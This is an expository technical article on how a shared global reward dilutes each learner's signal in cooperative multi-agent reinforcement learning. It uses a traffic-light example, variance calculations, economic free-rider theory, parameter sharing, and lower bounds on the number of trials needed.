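# Dilution of a Global Reward Signal as the Number of Learning Agents Grows

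## Shared reward and the problem of assigning credit

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several learning programs, called agents, act in one environment and all receive the same reward, a single number that rates what the whole group did. This global reward, $G$, gives every agent the same goal, but it also combines the effects of all their actions, so each agent's effect becomes harder to isolate as the group grows. Working out how much each agent's action contributed to $G$ is called the credit assignment problem.

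### The cooperative setting

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes its situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes, usually a set of probabilities over the possible actions. Exploration means sometimes taking an action that does not currently look best, because the agent learns nothing about actions it never tries.

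Suppose a city has 100 junctions, with one learning agent controlling the traffic lights at each. Once a minute, the agent at junction $i$ observes the queues on its own approaches and gives a green light to either north–south or east–west traffic. This choice is its action $a_i$, and $a_{-i}$ denotes the choices at the other 99 junctions. All 100 agents receive the same global reward $G$, which is the number of vehicles that finish their journeys anywhere in the city during that minute.

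This fits the definition of the field in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026), in which all agents share a single joint reward, which makes the problem cooperative. In the standard formal model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, each agent must also act on its own local observations, so execution is decentralised.

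A single learner could instead control all the lights. With two settings at each of 100 junctions, it would have to choose among $2^{100}$ joint actions, more than $10^{30}$, in every traffic condition. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, identify this exponential growth as a fundamental challenge for networks of agents, citing traffic, wireless communication and epidemics as examples. Splitting the job among 100 learners leaves each with two actions to compare, but someone then has to decide what reward each learner gets.

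### Why give every agent the same reward

The obvious alternative is a local reward, computed only from what happens at or near the agent. Each set of lights could earn a point for every vehicle that crosses its own junction. An agent trained on that reward will release cars into a road that is already full, because its reward doesn't count the jam it worsens at the next junction. All 100 agents could raise their own scores this way while traffic across the city slows down.

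Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, describe this as agents working at cross-purposes, and compare it to the tragedy of the commons, in which people who each pursue their own gain from a shared resource leave everyone worse off. Their survey treats reward design as an inverse problem, because the designer starts from the desired global behaviour and has to find local rewards that will produce it. Most sciences of large systems work in the other direction, from local rules to the global behaviour that follows. Wolpert and Tumer also point out that the designer of artificial agents can choose everything the agents pursue, while regulators of a human economy can only add penalties on top of what people already want.

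The simplest use of that freedom is to give every agent $G$ as its reward. This turns a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, into a common task. If agent $i$ raises its own reward by changing its action, it raises $G$ too, because the two are the same number. The best joint behaviour is also stable, because no agent can improve its reward by departing from it alone.

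Designers also use a shared reward for a practical reason. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that in some applications individual rewards are hard to define while a single reward for the whole group is trivial. In traffic control, for example, it is easy to count the vehicles that arrive, but working out how many of those arrivals to credit to a particular junction requires a theory of how traffic moves through the city, and a designer who had a good one might not need learning agents.

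Agents that share a reward can still fail to coordinate. Suppose the agents at two neighbouring junctions have settled on signal timings that work well together, and different timings would be better for the city, but only if both agents adopt them. An agent that switches alone lowers $G$ and learns to switch back, so both get stuck with the worse timings even though their interests don't conflict. This problem would remain even if each agent could measure its own effect on $G$ perfectly.

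### What the shared reward hides

An agent usually cannot determine from $G$ whether its own action helped. Suppose 2,000 vehicles complete their journeys in an ordinary minute. The agent at junction 37 tries the east–west setting, which adds 3 arrivals compared with the alternative. In the same minute, the other 99 agents, some of them exploring, make choices that reduce arrivals by 40, so $G$ is 1,963. Agent 37 observes only that it chose east–west and that $G$ was lower than usual.

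Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, consider credit assignment hardest in cooperative settings because, when all agents receive the same reward, it is difficult to determine whose actions produced the outcome. This problem arises even with two agents. If one does something useful while the other does something harmful, the shared reward reflects only the sum of the two effects.

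The shared reward still contains information about the effect of agent 37's choices, though. When agent 37 chooses at random between its two settings, the draw depends only on what that agent observes and is independent of the draws at the other junctions in the same minute. Over many minutes in which agent 37 sees the same queues, the other agents' effects on the reward therefore average out to about the same for both settings, and the difference between the two averages approaches 3. The shared reward is thus a correct signal obscured by cross-agent noise, meaning variation that comes from the other agents' actions, and the last resort is to collect more trials. *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell and Ng, 2005) proves that, in the worst case, the number of trials needed by algorithms that rely on a global reward alone grows at least roughly linearly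 with the number of agents.

The averaging argument also assumes that the other 99 policies stay fixed, but those agents are learning too. A setting that produced 3 extra arrivals last week may produce none once the agents at neighbouring junctions have changed their policies, so agent 37 cannot simply keep all its old data and wait for the noise to average out.

### A weak incentive is a different problem

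Economists have studied a similar-sounding problem. In 1972 Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that business firms exist partly because it is hard to measure what each member of a team contributes, which gives people reason to shirk and means someone has to monitor them. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) formalized the free-rider problem, but its conclusion mostly does not apply to learning agents.

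In the model, $n$ people each choose an effort $a_i$ at a private cost $c_i(a_i)$, and together they produce an output, which can again be written $G$. Nobody can observe individual effort, so pay can depend only on the total: member $i$ receives a share $s_i(G)$, and the shares must add up to $G$. From the group's point of view, member $i$ should work until one more unit of effort adds as much output as it costs:

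$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial a_i} = c_i'(a_i).$$

What member $i$ will actually do is work until the extra *pay* equals the extra cost:

$$s_i'(G)\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial a_i} = c_i'(a_i).$$

The two conditions agree only if $s_i'(G) = 1$, so that each member's pay rises by the full value of any increase in output. Since the shares add up to $G$, the rates $s_i'(G)$ add up to 1, so with two or more members they cannot all equal 1.

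Suppose $n$ team members share the output $G = \sum_i a_i$ equally, where $a_i$ is member $i$'s effort and each member bears a cost of $a_i^2/2$. Total output minus total cost is highest when each member supplies an effort of 1, but a member who maximizes their own share minus their own cost supplies only $1/n$. In a team of ten, this reduces output net of effort costs from 5 to 0.95.

The argument from derivatives covers only smooth sharing rules. Border's notes *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) give a proof that covers the rest. Suppose output falls short of the efficient level by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Any one of the $n$ members might have caused this by slacking, which at the efficient point would have saved that member effort worth about $\varepsilon$. Nobody can tell who slacked, so to deter all of them the rule must cut everyone's pay by about $\varepsilon$, or $n\varepsilon$ in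 total, but a rule that shares out all the output can cut total pay by only $\varepsilon$.

The solution is to drop the requirement that the members' shares add up to the total output. If every member gets a fixed sum when output reaches the efficient level and nothing when it falls short, full effort becomes an equilibrium. But Rasmusen (1987) notes in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that once output has fallen short, all the members would rather cancel the contract and share what there is, so they need to have promised that output to an outsider.

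Holmstrom's theorem does not apply to learning agents, because their reward is not money. A training program can send the number 2,000 to each of a hundred agents without dividing it among them. Every agent gets the full change in $G$, so $s_i'(G) = 1$, a condition that a human team with a balanced budget cannot meet. The traffic lights also have no private cost of effort. Giving each of them $G/100$ instead of $G$ would leave their best actions unchanged, and it would shrink the useful signal and the noise by the same factor, so learning would be statistically no harder or easier. If each agent's reward also subtracted a private cost, such as wear on its equipment, the size of the share would matter again and Holmstrom's problem would return.

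The members of Holmstrom's team face a different problem from the learning agents. In the free-rider model, output depends only on effort, with no random error, and each member works out the best effort given what the others do in equilibrium. Members know exactly what their effort is worth to the team but receive too little of that value. The traffic agent receives all the value of its actions, but as part of a shared reward that changes mostly for other reasons.

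The two literatures overlap when an employer has to judge effort from joint output. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, model this situation, comparing it to classical hypothesis testing, and find that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones. But the remedy they study is a better contract, which does not help an agent whose incentive is already right.

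### Credit among agents and credit over time

Credit assignment was a problem in reinforcement learning long before the field studied many agents. A checkers player who wins after forty moves does not know which moves won the game and which nearly lost it. This is temporal credit assignment. In *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, Agogino and Tumer discuss it alongside structural credit assignment, which they illustrate with robot soccer. When the team wins, the learning algorithm has to judge one player's contribution.

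Agogino and Tumer show that the two problems are formally equivalent by turning a problem of the first kind into one of the second. In the original problem, a single agent moves across a grid and collects rewards. The conversion places a separate decision-maker on every square, and each chooses in advance the direction in which the agent will leave that square. The agent learns nothing and follows these directions. One agent's sequence of choices has become a set of simultaneous choices by many decision-makers, and the total reward along the path is the decision-makers' $G$.

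Suppose the traveller collects $R_3$ on its first step, which brings it to square 3, and $R_4$ on leaving square 3. Then $G = R_3 + R_4$. If the decision-maker on square 3 had chosen a null action that ends the journey, the total would have been $R_3$. The difference is $R_4$, the reward that came after its choice, which is what an ordinary single-agent learner would credit to an action taken there. When many agents share a reward, however, each is normally given the whole of $G$, so this decision-maker is also credited with $R_3$, much as if a checkers move were credited with pieces captured before it.

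The equivalence has a practical limit. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so a learner assigning credit over time can discard those rewards without knowing anything else about the task. Simultaneous actions by different agents have no such ordering. A learner must know or estimate something about how the city's traffic works to discard the part of $G$ that junction 37 did not influence.

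Most real tasks require assigning credit both over time and among agents. A green light now may shorten a queue two kilometres away ten minutes later, after every agent has acted ten more times. *QUICR-Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* describes the usual approach, which handles the delay with methods such as Q-learning and divides credit among agents with custom reward functions. Q-learning learns to predict later reward from the present situation. This is not enough to divide credit, because an agent that could perfectly predict the city's future throughput from the city's current state would still need to know how much its own next action changes that throughput.

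### How an agent uses the number it receives

Value-based methods, Q-learning among them, estimate the future reward that follows each action and then favour the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods work on the policy directly, changing its parameters in the direction estimated to raise expected reward. In the simplest version, for a task with one step, agent $i$ has a policy $\pi_i$ with parameters $\theta_i$. It observes $o_i$, draws an action $a_i$, receives $G$ and makes the update

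$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The gradient of the log-probability is the score. It points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and $G$ determines how far to go. In tasks with many steps the return, the sum of rewards from that step onward, takes the place of $G$.

In the bad minute above, the update for agent 37 multiplies its score by 1,963, which makes the east–west setting more likely. In an average minute, the multiplier would have been 2,000. Every action is reinforced, and learning depends on small differences in the amount of reinforcement. A baseline $b$, subtracted from the reward, corrects this by changing the multiplier to $G - b$. With $b = 2{,}000$, the multiplier becomes $-37$. As long as $b$ does not depend on the agent's own action, the expected update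 stays the same and only the noise changes, because the score averages to zero over the actions the policy might draw. Here the baseline removes the constant 2,000 but not the effect of the 40 arrivals lost at other junctions, so the update pushes agent 37 away from a good action.

A centralised critic is a learned estimate of future reward that takes all agents' observations and actions as input during training. Each agent can act on its own observations alone, so the designer can discard the critic after training. In the basic version that Amato sets out, the critic produces one value for the joint action and the algorithm multiplies every agent's score by that value, so the critic does not separate the agents' contributions. It can smooth out randomness in the environment and in later rewards, but the value agent 37 receives still describes all 100 junctions.

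## How each added agent weakens the signal

The traffic example is too complicated for exact calculation, but a much smaller game has the same problem. Each of $n$ agents chooses $a_i = +1$ or $a_i = -1$, all at the same moment, and the global reward is the sum of the choices:

$$G = a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n.$$

The group does best when every agent chooses $+1$, but the agents start without this information and choose at random with equal probabilities. Each episode here is a single round of choices, after which every agent receives $G$ and must use it to adjust how likely it is to choose $+1$.

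### One episode's worth of evidence

Let $m_i$ be agent $i$'s average action, so that it chooses $+1$ with probability $(1+m_i)/2$. At the start $m_i = 0$, and the score with respect to $m_i$ is then simply $a_i$. The policy-gradient estimate from one episode is the reward times the score:

$$G\,a_i = a_i^2 + a_i\sum_{j\neq i} a_j = 1 + a_i\sum_{j\neq i} a_j.$$

The 1 is the signal, the true rate at which expected reward rises with $m_i$. The remaining $n-1$ terms are cross-agent noise. They are independent, and each equals $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The estimate therefore has mean 1 and variance $n-1$, so each added agent increases the variance by 1 without changing the mean. Subtracting a constant baseline from $G$ does not reduce the variance, because $G$ already has mean zero.

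Averaging over $K$ episodes reduces the standard deviation to $\sqrt{(n-1)/K}$. A reasonable test of whether agent $i$ can read the sign of its own effect is whether the mean lies two standard deviations above zero, which leaves roughly a 2% chance of a wrong reading. Setting $1 = 2\sqrt{(n-1)/K}$ gives

$$K = 4(n-1).$$

| Agents | Standard deviation of one estimate | Chance that one estimate has the wrong sign | Episodes needed |
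|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 25% | 36 |
| 100 | 9.95 | 42% | 396 |
| 10,000 | 99.995 | 49% | 39,996 |

All the agents can use the same episodes, since each multiplies the same $G$ by its own action. A team of 100 therefore needs 396 episodes in total, though about two agents will still estimate the wrong sign.

Wolpert and Tumer write in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* that the many other actions affecting $G$ "dilute" the effect of any one agent's action, and that the dilution gets worse as the collective grows. They compare this to stock options, which usually work better in small companies because an employee of a large one can hardly tell how their own work moves the share price. Under a free-rider model, the reason would instead be each employee's small stake. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes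 the noise in teams of language models as "every other agent's luck".

The variance grows close to linearly with the number of agents in at least one less artificial game. In the game Yang and Liu (2026) used in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, each agent placed one unit of demand on one of several resources with different capacities, and all agents shared a cost for congestion. The game has only one step, so they could compute the exact gradient and measure the variance of the estimates around it. The variance was 8.9 with 5 agents and about 5,700 with 1,500, so 300 times as many agents produced about 640 times the variance.

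### Slower learning towards the same optimum

The mean of the estimate is 1 however many agents there are. On average, each agent still moves towards $+1$, and the best joint action is for everyone to choose $+1$. Wolpert and Tumer call a system factored when every agent's own reward ranks its actions in the same order as $G$ does, so a team that shares $G$ is factored at any size.

A large team can still finish training with bad behaviour. Over the first 99 episodes, the useful pushes on an agent in a team of 100 add up to 99, while the sum of the random pushes has a standard deviation of 99, so a fair number of agents drift towards $-1$. If the step size is large, some of them will soon choose $-1$ almost every time and get little evidence about the alternative. Smaller steps and more episodes would fix this, though they would not correct a reward that favoured the wrong action.

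### Sum or average

Some designers, including Bagnell and Ng, define the global reward as the average of the individual contributions instead of the sum. With $G/n$ as the reward, the estimate has mean $1/n$ and variance $(n-1)/n^2$. Rescaling $G$ does not change the ratio of mean to standard deviation, which is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ here, so a team of 100 needs 396 episodes with either reward.

*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) proves that an averaged team reward converges to the mean individual reward as the team grows, so that its variance goes to zero, and treats this as a loss of information. In the present game an agent could multiply the average by $n$ and recover the sum exactly, so averaging by itself loses nothing. The loss becomes real when noise of fixed size enters after the averaging, for example from a measuring instrument with limited precision.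 If that noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the number of episodes becomes

$$K = 4(n-1) + 4n^2\sigma^2,$$

whereas adding the same noise to the sum costs only $4\sigma^2$ extra episodes. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a team of 10 that receives the average needs 40 episodes instead of 36. A team of 100 needs 796 instead of 396, and a team of 10,000 needs about 4 million instead of 40,000. Designers who have a choice should therefore avoid shrinking the reward before the point where fixed noise comes in.

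### When the other agents explore less

As agents learn, their choices become less random and add less noise to the reward. Suppose that 99 of the 100 agents have learned to choose $+1$ in 95% of episodes, while agent $i$ still chooses $+1$ and $-1$ with equal probability. Each of the others now contributes a variance of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ instead of 1, and agent $i$ can determine the sign of its own signal in about 75 episodes. However, it now needs a baseline because the others' choices add up to about 89 on average. Without one, it would need about 32,000 episodes.

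The gain disappears if agent $i$ also explores less. Suppose every agent chooses $+1$ with probability $p$, and agent $i$ compares the average of $G$ after its own $+1$ choices with the average after its $-1$ choices. The other agents give $G$ a variance of $4p(1-p)(n-1)$. Because agent $i$ makes the rarer choice less often, the variance of its comparison is this figure divided by $Kp(1-p)$. The factors of $p(1-p)$ cancel, leaving $4(n-1)/K$. The difference to detect is 2, so agent $i$ again needs $4(n-1)$ episodes. When every agent chooses $+1$ 95% of the time, that is 396 episodes, the same as at the start. In this game, exploring less loses less reward per episode, because fewer agents choose badly, but it doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed.

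In a large team, exploration by at least one agent usually disturbs the others, even if each agent explores rarely. If each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that at least one explores is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat call this the global exploration in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it is 40% for 10 agents and over 99% for 100. To keep it at 40%, a team of 100 would have to cut each agent's rate to about 0.5%.

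HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *CLEANing the Reward*, argue that gradually reducing exploration does not fully solve the problem, because agents may learn policies that rely on the random actions of others. In their test game, the reward depends on how close the agents' actions come to a target total, and performance fell when the agents stopped exploring after 1,000 episodes. An agent's best response to a group that is exploring may be a poor response once the group stops. More data from the exploring group would not correct this, because the exploration changes what the agents learn. This cannot happen in the plain sum, where $+1$ is best whatever the others do.

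Agents could also take turns. If everyone chose $-1$ in the first episode, and each agent then switched alone for one episode while the others stayed at $-1$, all 100 effects could be measured in 101 episodes with no cross-agent noise. This requires a schedule and a deterministic game, and the number of episodes still grows linearly with $n$.

### When the other agents are learning

In the plain sum, other agents' learning changes the average level of $G$ but not the right choice for agent $i$. In most tasks, it can change the right choice too. Suppose the 100 agents form 50 pairs, and each pair adds 1 to $G$ if its members choose alike and subtracts 1 if they differ. The right action for agent $i$ then depends on what its partner does. If the partner currently chooses $+1$ in 60% of episodes, agent $i$ should choose $+1$, and its estimate has a mean of 0.2.

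A pair playing alone would need 96 episodes to determine that sign. In the team of 100, where the other 49 pairs add a variance of 49, it would need about 5,000. The partner is also learning during those episodes and may favour $-1$ by the end, in which case much of agent $i$'s data supports the wrong action. Discarding old episodes would help agent $i$ follow its partner but would leave it fewer episodes to average. Dilution therefore makes drift more damaging, because a larger team needs its agents to stay nearly unchanged for longer.

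Matignon and colleagues point out that such drift violates the assumption that the environment responds to actions in a fixed way, which most single-agent methods need for their convergence guarantees. An agent that cannot observe its teammates also cannot directly tell why its reward has changed. A teammate may have adopted a new policy or made one exploratory choice, or the game itself may be random, and each calls for a different response.

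### Rewards with a threshold

In a majority vote, the noise stays bounded but the signal shrinks as agents are added. Let $n$ be odd, and let $G$ be $+1$ if more than half the agents choose $+1$ and $-1$ otherwise. Agent $i$ changes the result only when the other $n-1$ agents split evenly. With 101 agents choosing at random, this happens in 8% of episodes. The estimate $G\,a_i$ then has a mean of 0.08 and a variance just under 1, so agent $i$ needs about 627 episodes, compared with 400 for the sum. For large teams, the vote takes about 57% more episodes than the sum, and both counts grow linearly with $n$.

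Agent $i$ affects the outcome much less often once the group leans one way. If the other 100 agents choose $+1$ with probability 0.6, they split evenly in only 1% of episodes, and agent $i$ needs about 3,200 episodes even with a good baseline. By then the majority is right 98% of the time, so the group has little left to gain, but each member is still wrong in 40% of episodes and improves very slowly.

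In *Reinforcement learning in populations of spiking neurons*, Urbanczik and Senn (2009) found that a simulated population of neurons deciding by majority vote learned more slowly from the global reward alone as the population grew. They compare this to a class that takes an exam and learns only whether the majority passed, so a student who answered correctly may be punished for the mistakes of others. They propose broadcasting the vote as well as the reward. If most neurons fired and the decision was wrong, a neuron that stayed silent can then be credited with the right response. This works because the correct response for each neuron is the same as the correct group decision, which is not true of most teams.

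The signal weakens fastest when success requires every agent. The appendix to *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyzes a game in which the reward is 1 if all $n$ agents pick the same particular action out of two, and 0 otherwise. When the agents start by choosing at random, the gradient estimate has mean $2^{-n}$ and variance $2^{-n} - 2^{-2n}$. Adding agents lowers the variance, but the mean falls faster than the standard deviation, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation shrinks exponentially. Low variance alone therefore doesn't indicate a good signal. For the mean to be two standard deviations above zero after averaging over episodes, 10 agents need 4,092 episodes and 20 agents need more than 4 million.

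That test is somewhat harsh here, because a failed episode produces an estimate of zero and a successful one pushes every agent in the right direction. The difficulty is the wait for a successful episode, which averages 1,024 episodes with 10 agents and about a million with 20.

### Local influence and local pay

In the original game each agent affects only its own term of the sum, so the dilution comes entirely from rewarding every agent with the total. If agent $i$ received $a_i$ alone, its estimate would be exactly 1 in every episode. If the agents stood in a ring and each received the sum of its own action and its two neighbours' actions, the variance would be 2, and 8 episodes would be enough in a ring of any size.

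The number of episodes needed still rises slightly with team size if every agent has to be right at once, because a larger team has more members who might misread their evidence. But the chance of a misreading falls exponentially with the number of episodes, so a team ten times larger needs only a roughly fixed number of extra episodes, whereas a number proportional to $n$ would grow tenfold. This is why the number of trials need only grow as $\log n$ in Bagnell and Ng's positive result, which assumes that each agent directly influences a bounded number of neighbours, the learner observes the local rewards, and the agents explore well enough.

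Local rewards are safe in the ring because $+1$ is good for every agent. When an action helps the agent that takes it but harms others, as with the traffic lights that release cars into a full road, local rewards remove the noise but teach the wrong behaviour. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) calls this trade-off a reward dilemma. Bagnell and Ng's method avoids the problem by using local rewards only to estimate a model of the system, then choosing the policy that maximizes the whole group's average reward in that model.

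### One policy for all the agents

Parameter sharing can remove the dilution without changing the reward. Suppose all $n$ agents use the same policy, with one parameter $m$ in place of $m_1, \dots, m_n$. The gradient with respect to a shared parameter adds up the scores of all the agents and multiplies the sum by the common reward, a step that *TeamFlowRL* (2026) derives from the product rule. Here the scores add up to $G$, so the estimate is

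$$G\sum_i a_i = G^2.$$

Its mean is $n$, because raising $m$ now moves every agent at once. Its variance is $2n(n-1)$. The ratio of mean to standard deviation is therefore

$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{2n(n-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{2(n-1)}},$$

which is 0.75 for 10 agents and stays near 0.71 for large teams. Fewer than 8 episodes are enough at any size, compared with 396 for 100 separate learners.

The estimate is also never negative. If chance produces 56 choices of $+1$ and 44 of $-1$, then $G = 12$ and the update makes $+1$, the more common choice, more likely. If the numbers are reversed, then $G = -12$ and the update makes $-1$, now the more common choice, less likely. Both updates increase $m$. The shared policy can therefore learn from the imbalance across all the agents, even though any single agent's choice is obscured by the others.

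*Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) says that parameter sharing in effect multiplies the batch of training data by the number of matching agents. In this game, that overstates the gain. Dividing $4(n-1)$ episodes by $n$ gives about 4, but the true figure is about 8 because the noise term $a_i a_j$ appears in both agent $i$'s and agent $j$'s estimates and does not average out between them.

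This all assumes that the agents need the same action. Suppose half of them help the group by choosing $+1$ and the other half by choosing $-1$, and they cannot tell from their observations which half they belong to. A shared policy that favours either action gains as much from one half as it loses from the other. Its expected reward is zero at every value of $m$, while separate policies could reach $n$. More episodes would not help, because the shared policy cannot represent the right behaviour.

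*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a harsher example. The group earns 1 if the first half of the agents choose one of two actions and the second half choose the other, and 0 otherwise. The best shared policy has each agent toss a fair coin, which succeeds with probability $2/2^n$. For 10 agents, that is about 0.2% of the reward that separate policies can earn.

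The usual fix is to add an identifier to each agent's input, so that one network can produce different behaviour for different agents. *MD-BED* (2026), which concerns teams that design experiments, notes that this recovers individual behaviour while keeping shared parameters. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) tested identifiers on agents that had to move to landmarks of their own colour without being able to observe that colour. The identifiers supplied the missing information, but the different policies had to fit into the same parameters, and learning for some agents interfered with learning for others.

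Identifiers can also bring the dilution back. If the network treats each identifier separately, every agent in the sum game again has its own $m_i$, and the count returns to $4(n-1)$. Sharing within groups is a compromise. When $s$ agents share a parameter in a team of $n$, the estimate for that group has mean $s$ and variance $2s(s-1) + s(n-s)$, so the number of episodes is

$$K = \frac{4(n+s-2)}{s}.$$

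In a team of 100, two groups of 50 need about 12 episodes, ten groups of 10 need about 43, and 100 separate agents need 396. But grouping requires knowing which agents should act alike. If 99 agents should choose $+1$ and one should choose $-1$, a single shared policy will quickly learn to choose $+1$ for all 100, and the team will earn 98 instead of 100 no matter how long it trains.

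## How many trials a global reward requires

In the plus-or-minus-one game, each agent saw only its own action and $G$, so the other agents' choices looked like noise. A central learner that picks all the actions avoids this problem because it knows every action that led to the reward. Bagnell and Ng proved that even this learner needs a number of trials almost proportional to the number of agents if it observes only the global reward.

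### The task and the bound

Their task has one state, and each trial lasts one step. Each of the $n$ agents has a right action, which earns a local reward of 1, and a wrong action, which earns 0. The learner does not know which is which, but nothing in the task is random. After each trial it sees only the average of the local rewards, which is the fraction of agents that chose correctly:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(a_i).$$

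The best joint action gives $G = 1$. After $m$ trials, the learner must output a joint action that scores at least $1-\varepsilon$, for some fixed $\varepsilon$ below 0.05. For any learner, some assignment of right actions makes this impossible unless

$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n + \log(1/4)}{\log(n+1)},$$

where the logarithms are natural. If the learner uses random numbers, the requirement applies to its expected score.

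The proof counts the policies that the learner could output. Suppose first that the learner uses no randomness. Each trial returns a reward that takes one of $n+1$ values, from 0 to 1 in steps of $1/n$. The learner's choices depend only on the rewards so far, so the sequence of $m$ rewards determines its final policy. There are at most $(n+1)^m$ such sequences, so there are at most that many possible final policies.

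Suppose a separate fair coin toss decides which action is right for each agent. A policy chosen before the tosses is right for each agent with probability one half, so its score is the average of $n$ coin flips. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely such an average is to stray far from its mean, shows that the probability of scoring 0.9 or higher is at most $e^{-0.32n}$, where 0.32 is $2 \times 0.4^2$. For 100 agents, this bound is about 1 in $10^{14}$.

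The learner has a list of possible outputs instead of a single policy. By the union bound, the chance that at least one policy on the list scores 0.9 is at most the sum of the individual chances, $(n+1)^m e^{-0.32n}$. If this is below 1/4, the learner's expected score is below $\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times 0.9 = 0.925$, short of the required 0.95. Setting the product equal to 1/4 and solving for $m$ gives the bound. A randomized learner is a random choice among deterministic ones, so its average falls short too, and an average over assignments can only fall short if at least one assignment does. (The published proof prints one inequality the wrong way round, but the result stands.)

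With 100 agents, six trials allow about $10^{12}$ outputs, and the chance that any of them is good enough is at most 1.3%. With seven trials, the upper limit on that chance exceeds 1, so it cannot rule out seven trials, and the lower bound is 7. For 100,000 agents, the lower bound is 2,780 trials. Bagnell and Ng estimate that a network of 100,000 traffic lights would need "on the order of" 100,000 days of experience at one trial a day. That is 36 times the theorem's bound, because their notation drops logarithmic factors and constants.

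Specifying the right actions of $n$ agents takes $n$ bits of information, but one trial supplies at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, or 6.7 for a team of 100. This limit holds even with exact rewards and unlimited computing power, so a better baseline or a larger network cannot raise it. Value decomposition cannot raise it either if it has to learn each agent's value from $G$ alone.

### How close a learner can get

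Having the agents take turns switching, as in the plus-or-minus-one game, takes about $n$ trials. This uses the reward badly, because each trial settles only one yes-or-no question even though the reward could take $n+1$ values.

Mathematicians worked on better strategies long before multi-agent reinforcement learning existed. In *On Two Problems of Information Theory* (1963), Erdős and Rényi asked how many weighings it takes to find the false coins among $n$ coins, when false coins are lighter by a known amount and a scale shows the total weight of any chosen subset. Their second problem was to identify a hidden sequence of zeros and ones by proposing test sequences and learning only how many places match. Bagnell and Ng's task is the same problem, with a joint action as the test sequence and $nG$ as the number of matches.

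For five agents, Erdős and Rényi give four tests that always suffice: 11111, 11100, 01010 and 01101. Suppose these produce 2, 4, 3 and 4 matches. The first result means action 1 is right for exactly two agents. The second means both agents are among the first three, because otherwise there would be at most 2 matches. That leaves 11000, 10100 and 01100. The third test rules out 10100, which would match it in only one place, and the fourth rules out 11000, which would match it in only two, so the answer is 01100.

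The saving grows with the number of agents. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) gives the known bounds for large $n$, where the best possible learner needs between about $n/\log_2 n$ and $2n/\log_2 n$ trials. The upper bound comes from 1960s constructions that fix every test in advance, and no such method can do better.

*The exact asymptotic constant in the metric dimension of Jaccard space* (2026) describes one such construction, due to Lindström, in which $m$ weighings can handle as many coins as there are ones in the binary forms of the numbers from 1 to $m$. For $m = 39$, that is exactly 100 coins. The agents' task takes one more trial, in which every agent plays action 1, to convert matches into weights.

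| Trials in the noiseless task | 100 agents | 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bagnell and Ng's lower bound, for a score within 5% of the best | 7 | 2,780 |
| Lower bound for finding every right action | 16 | 6,021 |
| Enough with Lindström's tests | 40 | 14,717 |
| Enough when changing one agent at a time | 100 | 100,000 |

Bagnell and Ng's bound therefore grows at the right rate and is too low by at most a factor of about five. With exact rewards, 100,000 agents need fewer than 100,000 trials if something coordinates their exploration and decodes the results.

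Erdős and Rényi showed that when $n$ is large, about $2n/\log_2 n$ random joint actions are almost always enough to identify every agent's correct choice. The factor of 2 arises because close to half the agents usually choose correctly in a random joint action. With 100,000 agents, the number of correct choices has a standard deviation of only 158, so each reward carries about 9.4 bits of information instead of the maximum of 16.6.

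Decoding is harder because the learner has to find the one assignment that agrees with every reward it has seen, and a brute-force search would go through $2^n$ candidates. *Quantitative Group Testing and Pooled Data in the Linear Regime* (2024) notes that approximate message passing, a fast decoding method, needs a number of random tests proportional to $n$ even without noise. Fewer tests are enough if they are carefully designed. Bshouty's *Optimal Algorithms for the Coin Weighing Problem with a Spring Scale* gives a set of about $2n/\log_2 n$ tests whose results a Fourier transform can decode quickly.

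Ordinary trial-and-error search needs many more trials. *Reducing the Arity in Unbiased Black-Box Complexity* (2012) cites a proof that a search needs on the order of $n\log n$ trials if it creates each new attempt by randomly altering one earlier attempt, without favouring any agent or action. Most of those trials go towards correcting the last few mistakes. When only one of 100 agents is still wrong, changing one agent at random picks the wrong one only once in 100 attempts on average.

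### When the rewards are noisy

In Bagnell and Ng's first demonstration, the right action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and the wrong action does so with probability 0.2. Even if the learner knows every agent's action and which actions are right, the total of $n$ such rewards still has a variance of $0.16n$. This noise changes how fast the required number of trials grows with $n$.

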